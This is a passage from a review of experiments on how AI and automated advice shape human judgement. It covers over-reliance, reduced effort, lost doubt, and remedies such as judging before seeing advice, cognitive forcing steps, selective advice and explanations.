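Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had already tested something similar in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021). Their 24 participants each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft on a simulated air traffic display, with eight seconds to decide whether each pair would pass too close together. For half the pairs, they saw the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. The table compares decisions made with the aid to matched decisions made without it. The times are averages for correct answers.

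| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Time with aid | Time without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

People were no faster when the aid recommended the correct answer, but they took almost half a second longer to answer correctly when it recommended the wrong one. This would be expected if a recommendation blocks evidence for the opposing answer. In the fitted model, evidence built up more slowly for the opposing answer and slightly faster for the recommended one. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version in which the recommendation could shift the evidence totals at the start, as anchoring would, and found no support for it.

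Blocked evidence cannot produce an answer by itself, because the person still needs some evidence from the aircraft to reach the threshold. This may be why the aid did little harm. People were right in about 92% of the decisions they made with the aid, three percentage points more than without it. Given the gains and losses in the table, an aid that was right about 76% of the time would have left overall accuracy unchanged.

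The participants had strong reasons to keep looking, however. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting a right one. They knew from the instructions that the penalty was much larger, but not its exact size. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which the same team varied the aid's reliability. People mostly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an adviser. When the aid was right 95% of the time, the recommendation itself added to their evidence for an answer. Blocked evidence may therefore be typical only of guidance that people have reason to check.

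The source of the advice can also change how much evidence people require. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. In the first of two experiments, people responded 90 milliseconds more slowly when the advice was labelled as coming from AI rather than from other participants. In the fitted model, the delay came from a higher decision threshold, meaning people were more cautious. Every X-ray came with advice, so the experiment could compare AI advice with human advice, but could not show whether either biases people toward an answer before they weigh the evidence.

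Guidance can also mislead people who have already formed their own judgement. In the art experiment described earlier, misleading advice lowered people's accuracy even though they had recorded their own answers first. Anchoring might matter more for numerical estimates, where people can start at the suggested figure and stop adjusting too soon. The aircraft task had only two possible answers, so it could not show this effect.

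### Gathering less evidence

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested whether guidance makes people look at less evidence by recording what 181 professional recruiters looked at. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Sections of each CV stayed hidden until the recruiter clicked on them, so clicks and time showed how much evidence the recruiter had gathered. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so every decision had a correct answer.

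Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised with it and received feedback before making the 32 decisions in the main analysis.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application and clicked less than recruiters with the 75% AI, which is direct evidence that better guidance can reduce effort. But recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time and clicked more than those with no AI, seemingly because a mediocre recommendation gave them something extra to check.

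The evidence that less effort led to worse decisions is weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI on both of Dell'Acqua's measures of accuracy, but on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions, the difference could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, a correct decision scores 10 if the recruiter is extremely confident and 6 if the recruiter has no confidence. Recruiters with the 85% AI could therefore have made just as many correct decisions but felt less sure about them.

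Recruiters with either AI did better on average than recruiters without one, though popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with low-quality AI is shaky, and the comparison with no AI contradicts the experiment's results.

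*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that crowding out did less harm. Participants earned money for correctly judging whether statements were true, and some statements came with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that they were true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident that a statement was true or false, but their own information became only slightly less precise. They judged statements more accurately with the AI's assessments than without them, so the direct benefit of the guidance outweighed the lost effort.

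The same participants also gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants overestimating how informative their own view of a statement was. Participants responded to the AI's assessments about as strongly as they should have. Errors in combining their own view with the AI's assessment accounted for at least 7.7% of their wrong answers. People can therefore put in less effort because of guidance and still rely on it too little.

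The two experiments gave people different information, which might explain some of the contrast. The recruiters knew how often their AI was right overall. The fact-checkers saw the AI's confidence level for each statement, so they could put less effort into the statements where their own work was least likely to help.

### When less effort is rational

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people process information according to its expected value and how hard it is to get. Reliable guidance reduces the value of looking at the information oneself, so a sensible person will look less.

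In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) model a person who makes the best possible trade between accuracy and effort. A machine supplies accurate but incomplete information that takes no effort to obtain, and the person can put in effort to learn more. The machine's information never lowers overall accuracy, but it can make certain kinds of error more common, and the person sometimes works harder than they would without it.

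The same mathematics can describe a suggestion that is right with probability q. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each unit of information costs λ, where information means a reduction in uncertainty (measured as entropy). The best policy is to keep looking until the chance of being right reaches

A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ))

If the guidance already offers a better chance than A, the person should copy it without looking. Otherwise, a formula in the *Electronic Companion* to the paper gives the share of suggestions that the person will end up following:

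share followed = q / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − q) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

With λ = 0.72, a person working alone on a task with two equally likely answers scores A = 80%. With guidance that is right 70% of the time, they follow about 83% of the suggestions. The table shows how this person would do with various kinds of guidance, depending on how accurate they believe it is. "Effort" is the amount of information they plan to gather, compared with working alone.

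| Guidance | Effort | Score when guidance is right | Score when guidance is wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| q = 70%, believed 70% | 57% | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| q = 50%, believed 70% | 57% | 95% | 44% | 70% |
| q = 90%, believed 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| q = 50%, believed 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

When guidance is right 70% of the time and the person knows this, they do 43% less work and score exactly what they would have scored alone, so the whole benefit is saved effort. But their score on cases where the guidance is wrong drops from 80% to 44%. An experiment that tested only those cases would make a sensible way to save effort look like a serious failure.

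Overestimating the guidance does real harm. When guidance is right half the time, someone who believes it is right 70% of the time loses ten points, and someone who believes the figure is 90% loses thirty. Saving effort may also make sense to people when others suffer from their errors, as a patient does when a doctor checks a scan less carefully. It could also have made sense to participants in the face experiment, whose pay did not depend on their accuracy.

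The model also explains how guidance can increase effort. Suppose the same person starts out 85% sure of an answer and so would not look further. A contrary suggestion from a source that is right 75% of the time would leave them only about 65% sure, so they would start looking.

More worryingly, in Dell'Acqua's own model a more accurate AI can lead to less accurate decisions. The model assumes that a recruiter either checks the AI's answer, which reveals the correct one for certain but lowers the recruiter's payoff by C, or accepts it unchecked. If a correct decision is worth 1 and C is 0.2, checking is worth 0.8. A recruiter whose AI has a 75% chance of being right will therefore check and always decide correctly. If the chance is 85%, the recruiter won't check, and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, which leaves the recruiter better off but gives the employer worse decisions.

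In the model of Boyacı and colleagues, people can check a little more or a little less, and they stop once they are sure enough. Better guidance then never lowers the accuracy of someone who knows how good the guidance is. The danger in Dell'Acqua's model therefore depends on how finely people can adjust their checking. His model treats checking as all or nothing, but his recruiters could open one section of a CV at a time, which is closer to gradual checking.

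### No longer saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on guidance require participants to answer, so they cannot show whether guidance stops people from doubting that they know enough to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and randomly assigned which participants had access to its answers.

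In Studies 1 to 3, people with access could choose whether to see the AI's answer to each question, but in Study 4 the answer appeared automatically. In the conditions marked "paid", participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives percentages of all questions. The results for Studies 1a and 1b cover only declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
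|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had to ask for the AI's answer. In the unpaid part of Study 2, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Of that 34-point increase, 16 points match the fall in declining, so about half of the extra errors came from people losing the doubt that would have led them to decline. The other 18 points match the fall in correct answers, which implies that the AI also drew people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

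In the same unpaid groups, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI who declined to answer and then reported no confidence could explain only a small part of this gap. Even if everyone who declined had rated their confidence at zero, the people without AI who did answer would have averaged only about 36.

In Study 2, paying participants for accuracy reduced their average number of requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and correct answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17%. In Studies 3 and 4, where participants saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question, those with AI also declined to answer more often when paid, though still far less often than people without AI. None of the three studies supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining.

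Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure. Both groups in Study 2 gave more wrong answers than right ones. Based on the study's averages, people with AI lost about 6.4 cents per question, and people without AI lost about 1.3 cents. So people declined to answer too rarely even without AI, and access to it made this problem much worse.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who declined to answer less often cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants may not have known that. Someone who expects an AI to be right about a film 80% of the time has good reason to answer. If that expectation is wrong, they have misjudged the AI but haven't lost the ability to doubt. The expectation could even be reasonable, since the researchers tried the questions on newer models, including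 GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and found that all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Asking participants how accurate they thought the AI was would help to distinguish misplaced trust from a more general loss of doubt.

An experiment in which the advice is nearly always wrong also cannot measure the net effect of partly accurate advice. If the AI had been right on most questions, people who stopped declining to answer would have gained correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the rate of declining falls as much when the advice is usually right.

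### Advice that lowers confidence

AI advice can also make people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, 440 participants predicted how much money another person had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction.

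Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected it. Whether people moved toward the advice also depended on their confidence. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved their prediction toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence.

This result is compatible with the rise in confidence in the film experiments, because the situations differed. The people predicting a sum of money had already committed to an answer, and the AI always disagreed with it. Many of the people answering film questions probably had only a vague guess, and the AI gave them a definite answer. Their later confidence was usually in an answer they had taken from the AI.

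An AI's answer can lower or raise the confidence of people who reason well. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 75% of the time. If they are 80% sure of one of two possible answers and the AI chooses the other, they should keep their answer, but their confidence should fall to about 57%. If they have no real idea what colour a turtle was in a film, they can take the AI's answer, and their confidence rises to 75%.

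Unlike Soleimanof and Neufeld, Marcoccia and colleagues did not record first answers, so their averages could hide people who had an answer in mind and became less sure of it. Soleimanof and Neufeld lacked the no-advice group that Marcoccia and colleagues had, so some of the drop in confidence might have come simply from being asked to reconsider.

### Which route attitude might strengthen

People who think well of AI probably expect its suggestions to be right more often. In the effort model, they therefore look less, and they make less accurate decisions when the guidance is worse than they expect. Dell'Acqua proves that, in his model, people who underestimate AI make more accurate decisions because they check more often. But he assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which rules out any harm from rejecting an AI that is better than the person.

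Reduced effort also fits the face experiment best, because people with fewer misgivings about AI seemed to get less information from the faces. Blocked evidence alone would have made them agree with suggestions more often, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

A favourable attitude toward AI might also weaken doubt about its guidance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which people asked for advice less often when confident in themselves and more often when confident in the adviser. Someone who expects AI to be right would be quicker to consult it and have less reason to reject its advice. Attitude should matter least for anchoring, since a suggestion can serve as a starting point even for someone who doesn't believe it.

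None of these experiments tests whether a general attitude toward AI strengthens any of the four effects. The closest evidence comes from *Automated decision aids*, in which people who accumulated more evidence directly from the aid's recommendations also trusted it more. But this is trust in one aid, and it could be either a cause or an effect of how people used the recommendations. The earlier aircraft experiment found no significant link between trust and how much people gained or lost from the aid, but with 24 participants and a strict criterion for significance, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been significant.

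van Maanen and colleagues have data that could take this further. Their participants completed a short version of the GAAIS after judging the X-rays, and although the paper does not report the results, the raw data are public. Anyone could check whether people with favourable attitudes set a lower threshold for AI advice or accumulated evidence differently. The first experiment had only 46 participants, however, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.4. The link between attitude and performance in the face experiment was only about half that strong.

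## Procedures that make people judge for themselves

If AI guidance leads people to look less carefully or doubt themselves less, an obvious remedy is a procedure that makes them look for themselves before they accept a suggestion. This can reduce over-reliance by helping people tell wrong suggestions from right ones, or by making them follow fewer suggestions, right or wrong.

The table compares two invented procedures with the usual display, in a task with two possible answers.

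| | Follows right guidance | Follows wrong guidance | Score at q = 50% | Score at q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual display | 90% | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| Procedure A | 90% | 30% | 80% | 88% |
| Procedure B | 78% | 30% | 74% | 77% |

Both procedures cut over-reliance from 50% to 30%, so they would look equally good in a study that measured only over-reliance. But only procedure A helps people recognise wrong suggestions. Under procedure B, d′ calculated from agreement stays at about 1.3 and only the criterion changes. Following the guidance less often still helps when the guidance is poor, so B raises the score by four points when q is 50%, but it lowers the score by nine points when q is 90%.

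Suppose a procedure raises accuracy by W points on wrongly advised cases and lowers it by R points on rightly advised ones. It then improves the overall score only if

q < W / (W + R)

Procedure B helps overall only if the guidance is right less than about 63% of the time. Procedure A does no harm in cases where the guidance is right, so it helps overall if the guidance is ever wrong.

Researchers can apply this test directly when people record a first answer before seeing the advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once. When there are no first answers, researchers can use a control group that answers without advice, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the people who see its advice do. The advice has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, an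 acceptance rate of 75%. Averaging these rates separately for right and wrong advice shows whether people were selective.

### Judging before seeing the guidance

Trainee teachers who answered before seeing AI guidance handled wrong guidance well in an experiment at a Chinese university. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainees to three groups of 80. The first group recorded an answer, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. The second saw the recommendation before answering, and the third worked without AI.

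Each of the 12 classroom scenarios offered four teaching plans and four rationales. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the rationale matched a key reviewed by seven experts. In the two AI groups, six recommendations matched the key and six contained a deliberate error. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation attributed the silence to a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

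When the recommendation was misleading, people who had judged first got 53.5% of the answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who had seen the recommendation first (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). People who judged first also copied the misleading plan and rationale in full less often, 25.8% of the time compared with 46.8%. People who saw the misleading recommendation first did worse than the group without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group.

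When the recommendation was sound, participants who judged first scored 65.2% and the other group scored 66.2%. The difference was not significant (odds ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but the interval is wide. Starting from 66.2%, an odds ratio of 0.82 gives an accuracy of about 62%, and the ends of the interval give about 54% and 69%. Judging first might therefore lower accuracy by twelve points when the advice is good, or raise it by three. The odds ratio implies a bigger difference than the raw scores partly because Yan's model adjusts for pretest scores. Yan notes that the study was not designed to show that the two orders work equally well.

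How much this uncertainty matters depends on how accurate the guidance is. Judging first raised scores by about 16 points when the advice was misleading. If it lowers them by one point when the advice is sound, as in the raw scores, it improves the overall score whenever the guidance is right less than 94% of the time. With the larger loss implied by the adjusted odds ratio, that limit drops to 78%, and to 57% at the unfavourable end of the interval. The procedure clearly helped with Yan's recommendations, which were right half the time, but it might not help with a much more accurate AI.

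If judging first makes people reject correct advice more often, the most likely reason is that they cling to an answer once they have given it. The dermatology data described earlier seem to show this, since professionals who started out wrong switched to the right answer only 10% of the time when the advice was correct. However, they all judged before seeing the advice, so the data can't show whether they would have accepted more of it if they had seen it straight away.

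Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared the two orders using a face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. Each of their 86 participants judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the model's prediction visible, and 40 by answering first and seeing the prediction only if it contradicted their answer. The table shows the accuracy implied by the published results. Its first row covers the answers people gave in the third condition before seeing any prediction.

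| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any prediction | 89% | 74% | 88% |
| Prediction shown at once | 94% | 72% | 92% |
| Prediction shown only after disagreement | 96% | 62% | 93% |

People did stick to some of their first answers. They kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the prediction was right, and a right answer 84% of the time when the prediction was wrong, so they gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones.

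This selectiveness was useful because the model was right in only about 64% of the disagreements. Participants would have matched that rate by always switching to the model's answer, and would have been right in 36% if they had never switched. They were right in 68%, which made them slightly more accurate overall than the model alone.

Even so, when the prediction was wrong, people did significantly worse with this procedure than when they saw the prediction from the start, the opposite of Yan's result. This is partly due to the procedure. People whose first answer matches a wrong prediction see nothing that might make them reconsider, and people whose first answer is right see a wrong prediction that gives them a reason to change it. Their final accuracy could therefore be no higher than the 74% they got right at first. Also, unlike in Yan's study, showing the prediction from the start did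 little harm, so judging first had little harm to prevent. The comparison depends on only nine pairs with wrong predictions.

Excluding pairs on which people's first answer matched the model's error makes the procedure look better than it was, because people had got those pairs wrong by themselves. Kokje and colleagues point out that the procedure does better than the ordinary display when those pairs are excluded.

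Judging first need not take much longer. In Yan's experiment, the people who saw the recommendation first spent somewhat more time on the task, although they also got an extra prompt to review their answers. In the face-matching experiment, people had to answer a second time on only about 15% of the pairs.

### Steps that oblige people to think

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept a suggestion. Medicine already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

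Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others were assigned to one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove, with the three forcing designs combined. The column for right suggestions is calculated from the other two.

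| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's errors, since people without AI did much better on the meals it got wrong than people with forcing did.

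The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives little reason to think that forcing fails people who dislike mental effort, although they conclude that it mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard. They divided participants at the median and used a strict score that required both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised that score from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, and only the high group's gain was significant. When only the choice of ingredient to remove was scored, the high group gained 21 points and the low group 17, both significant. Judging from the standard errors, the difference between the groups' gains could be due to chance on either score.

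Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than suggestions shown immediately (2.64). People with a high need for cognition also said they would be less keen to use the forcing designs often. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a procedure protects people from errors.

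Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps in AI-assisted writing, where the user has to judge a whole plan and draft. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

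People who identified assumptions missed the errors less often than people who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The comparison shows only that identifying assumptions worked better than the what-if question, though Ghosh and colleagues call this step the most effective at reducing over-reliance. On the two tasks without errors, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they wrongly rejected the AI's work.

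A model in the paper's appendix that adjusts for personal traits and task differences gives the opposite ranking. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions step, 52% with no step and 58% with the what-if question. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong assessments as right. In that case, the adjusted results would favour the assumptions step over no step. Someone would need to check the data before using this experiment to recommend either one.

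The steps did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. People rated the assumptions step as less mentally demanding than both steps together. They found the combination the most helpful, though it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

A gentler approach is to show people how much they are relying on AI without requiring them to act on it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a writing interface that shows how closely a user's text resembles the AI's suggestions. Four people tried it, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. That awareness might help someone who wants to keep their own style, but Welzel and Vincent did not test whether it helps people notice errors.

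### Showing guidance only on some cases

Another approach is to withhold guidance where people do well without it. Suppose someone is right on 90% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones, and sees equal numbers of each. An AI is right on 75% of both kinds. Alone, the person scores 72.5%, and by copying every suggestion they score 75%. If they see suggestions only on unfamiliar cases and copy those, they score 82.5%. They don't need to recognise which suggestions are wrong, because the procedure withholds guidance on the familiar cases, where copying it would lower their accuracy.

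It is hard to know which cases those are. The simplest solution is to let people decide when they want advice, which Kokje and colleagues tested in another experiment with 80 people. Participants asked for the prediction on 26.5% of the face pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when it was always on the screen. For a typical participant, the fitted model implies that choosing when to see predictions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the predictions were right and raised it by about six when they were wrong. Only the loss was statistically significant, and only barely. Because about 92.5% of the predictions were right, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

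People were also more likely to follow advice they had asked for. They probably asked when they were unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a wrong answer. People do not always ask so sparingly. In the film experiments described earlier, unpaid participants requested the AI's answer to more than five of the six questions, even though it was nearly always wrong.

A system could instead give advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on these systems, including one tailored to each person's strengths. Such a system needs a record of how well the person decides without help, so the person has to keep handling some cases alone.

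Withholding some advice also changes how people respond to the rest. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either always or only sometimes. When the AI gave advice selectively, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of it, while the others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that selective advice spares people who feel knowledgeable the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with their own view.

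However, all the advice in that experiment was sound, and the AI withheld it at random, so accepting more of it could only help. Exploratory results suggest that it did make the self-described experts more accurate. The experiment didn't test whether people would also accept wrong advice more readily, which might have led to more errors.

The most thorough way to protect people's judgement is never to show them the AI's guidance. They answer independently, and a computer combines their answers with the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining answers this way improves accuracy. Kokje and colleagues also cite a study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained face examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy.

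Having a computer combine the person's answer with the AI's can work because the computer can weight the AI's answer by its accuracy, whereas people may rely on it too much or too little. But the computer needs a measure of how strong the person's evidence is, usually a confidence rating. In the face experiment, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so combining the answers might have helped little. The person also gives up the final decision, which may be unacceptable where someone has to take responsibility for it.

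### Practice with errors and stated accuracy

Telling people how accurate the guidance is can help them decide how much to rely on it, but a single percentage doesn't show which suggestions are wrong. Even so, in the effort model described earlier, knowing the true figure would eliminate the whole loss from overestimating half-right guidance.

In the earlier face-matching experiment with accuracy labels, Kokje and colleagues found that participants followed predictions more when the label implied high accuracy than when it implied low accuracy, although only the label differed. An exaggerated accuracy figure would therefore encourage over-reliance, and even a correct one could mislead someone whose cases are harder than those used to measure it.

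Warning people that an AI can make mistakes is probably much less useful than giving them a measured error rate. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study knew that their aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Practice with feedback might achieve more, because it could teach people what the AI's mistakes look like, but there is little evidence that it does. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to an algorithm's accuracy without knowing the figure. However, people can rely less on a worse algorithm without recognising its errors. Shaw and Nave paired feedback with rewards, and all the recruiters who used AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment had both practice and information about its accuracy, so neither experiment can show what practice with errors achieves by itself.

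Short practice may also give people the wrong impression of an AI's accuracy. After ten cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time, about 35% of users will not have seen it make a mistake. With an AI that is right half the time, about 17% will have seen it get at least seven out of ten right. A trainer could prevent this by including a fixed number of errors in the practice cases and telling people how common errors are in normal use. Without that information, practice with many errors could make people too suspicious of a good system.

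It is also unclear whether these procedures improve people's judgement once they no longer have the guidance. Two weeks after the main experiment, Yan gave participants six new scenarios without AI. Those who had judged first got 47.2% right, compared with 40.8% for those who had seen recommendations first and 45.2% for those who had never used AI. The differences could easily be due to chance.

### People with favourable attitudes toward AI

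None of these experiments shows that a procedure helps people with favourable attitudes in particular. Yan asked participants how often they used AI, but not what they thought of it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more also followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. But participants rated their trust after using the system, and the researchers did not test whether forcing helped trusting people more than others.

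Ghosh and colleagues came closest, because they measured trust in generative AI before the tasks. This trust did not significantly predict how accurately people assessed the AI's work. Letting the effect of the forcing steps vary with participants' traits also did not significantly improve their model of accuracy (p = 0.27). But that test covered several traits together, so it could have missed an effect of trust alone.

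A procedure that makes enthusiasts follow AI guidance less often could also make their judgements less accurate if the AI is good. Kokje and colleagues cite another face-matching study, by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, in which people who trusted automation more gained more from an algorithm's help. Enthusiasts would need a procedure that helps them reject the AI's errors and still gain from its help.

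Which procedure might help enthusiasts depends on why they make more errors. If they look less carefully because an answer is already on the screen, having them judge the case before they see the AI's answer should help. If they look carefully but give the AI too much weight, they may still abandon a correct first answer, and accurate information about the AI's reliability might help more. If they are simply worse at the task, they will still make more errors than other people under either procedure.

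Repeating the face experiment with a random half of participants judging each face before seeing the card, and the rest following the usual order, could help separate these explanations. Everyone would complete the attitude questionnaire well beforehand. If d′ again fell by 0.19 per point of attitude in the usual order, and judging first removed that drop, about 630 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If judging first only halved the drop, the experiment would need about 2,500 people. It would also need a control condition without guidance.

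## What the AI itself can say or withhold

Besides having users judge first or complete forcing steps, designers can change what the AI does. It can give an answer alone or with an explanation, state how confident it is, decline to advise, or ask the user a question first. Like those procedures, each option might help people tell right advice from wrong, or might only make them follow more or less advice regardless of whether it is right.

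### Explanations

Explanations might expose an AI's errors, because a wrong answer often rests on a bad reason that a careful reader could spot. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Across three experiments, 791 students each read 16 CVs and decided which job applicants met a list of requirements. Some worked alone. The rest saw recommendations, supposedly from recruiting software, that were right for 75% of the CVs, and some of these students also saw an explanation.

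In two experiments the explanation was a heatmap, which coloured the words that mattered most to the recommendation. In the third it was a bar chart showing how fully the applicant met each requirement. Cecil and colleagues expected the chart to make errors easier to notice, for example when the software rejected an applicant whose bars were all full.

The table shows the share of correct decisions. The columns for right and wrong advice combine students with and without explanations.

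| | No advice | Advice right | Advice wrong | All advice, unexplained | All advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar chart | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by less than two points in each of the three experiments, and none of these gains was significant. They also didn't reliably help people reject wrong advice. The odds ratios for doing so were 1.26, 0.75 and 1.07, none significantly different from 1. The bar chart did make people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues suggest that these people found the errors easier to detect, but that should also have made them more accurate.

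Cecil and colleagues measured attitudes toward AI but used them only as a control variable. Their public data cover 1,403 people in five experiments, each with correct advice, incorrect advice and a control group. Anyone could use these data to check whether people who favour AI rejected less of the incorrect advice. If the control group answered the attitude questions, the data would also show whether those people do worse without advice.

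Written reasons can increase over-reliance on AI. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied a verdict that was right 80% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, people's answers matched it 71% of the time if they saw it alone and 77% if they also saw written reasons. People without AI made the same mistakes 53% of the time, so these were hard cases. The reasons also led people to reject fewer right verdicts, and accuracy did not change significantly. They increased the average judgement time from about 6 seconds to 11.

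In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of the questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing the AI's explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Some explanations help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with computers, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Users can check these explanations against the question. A heatmap shows which words influenced the software, but not whether the applicant meets the requirements. Unlike a description of how the algorithm worked, a note that one earring was missing would have given people in the face experiment something to look for.

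### Advice split by type of evidence

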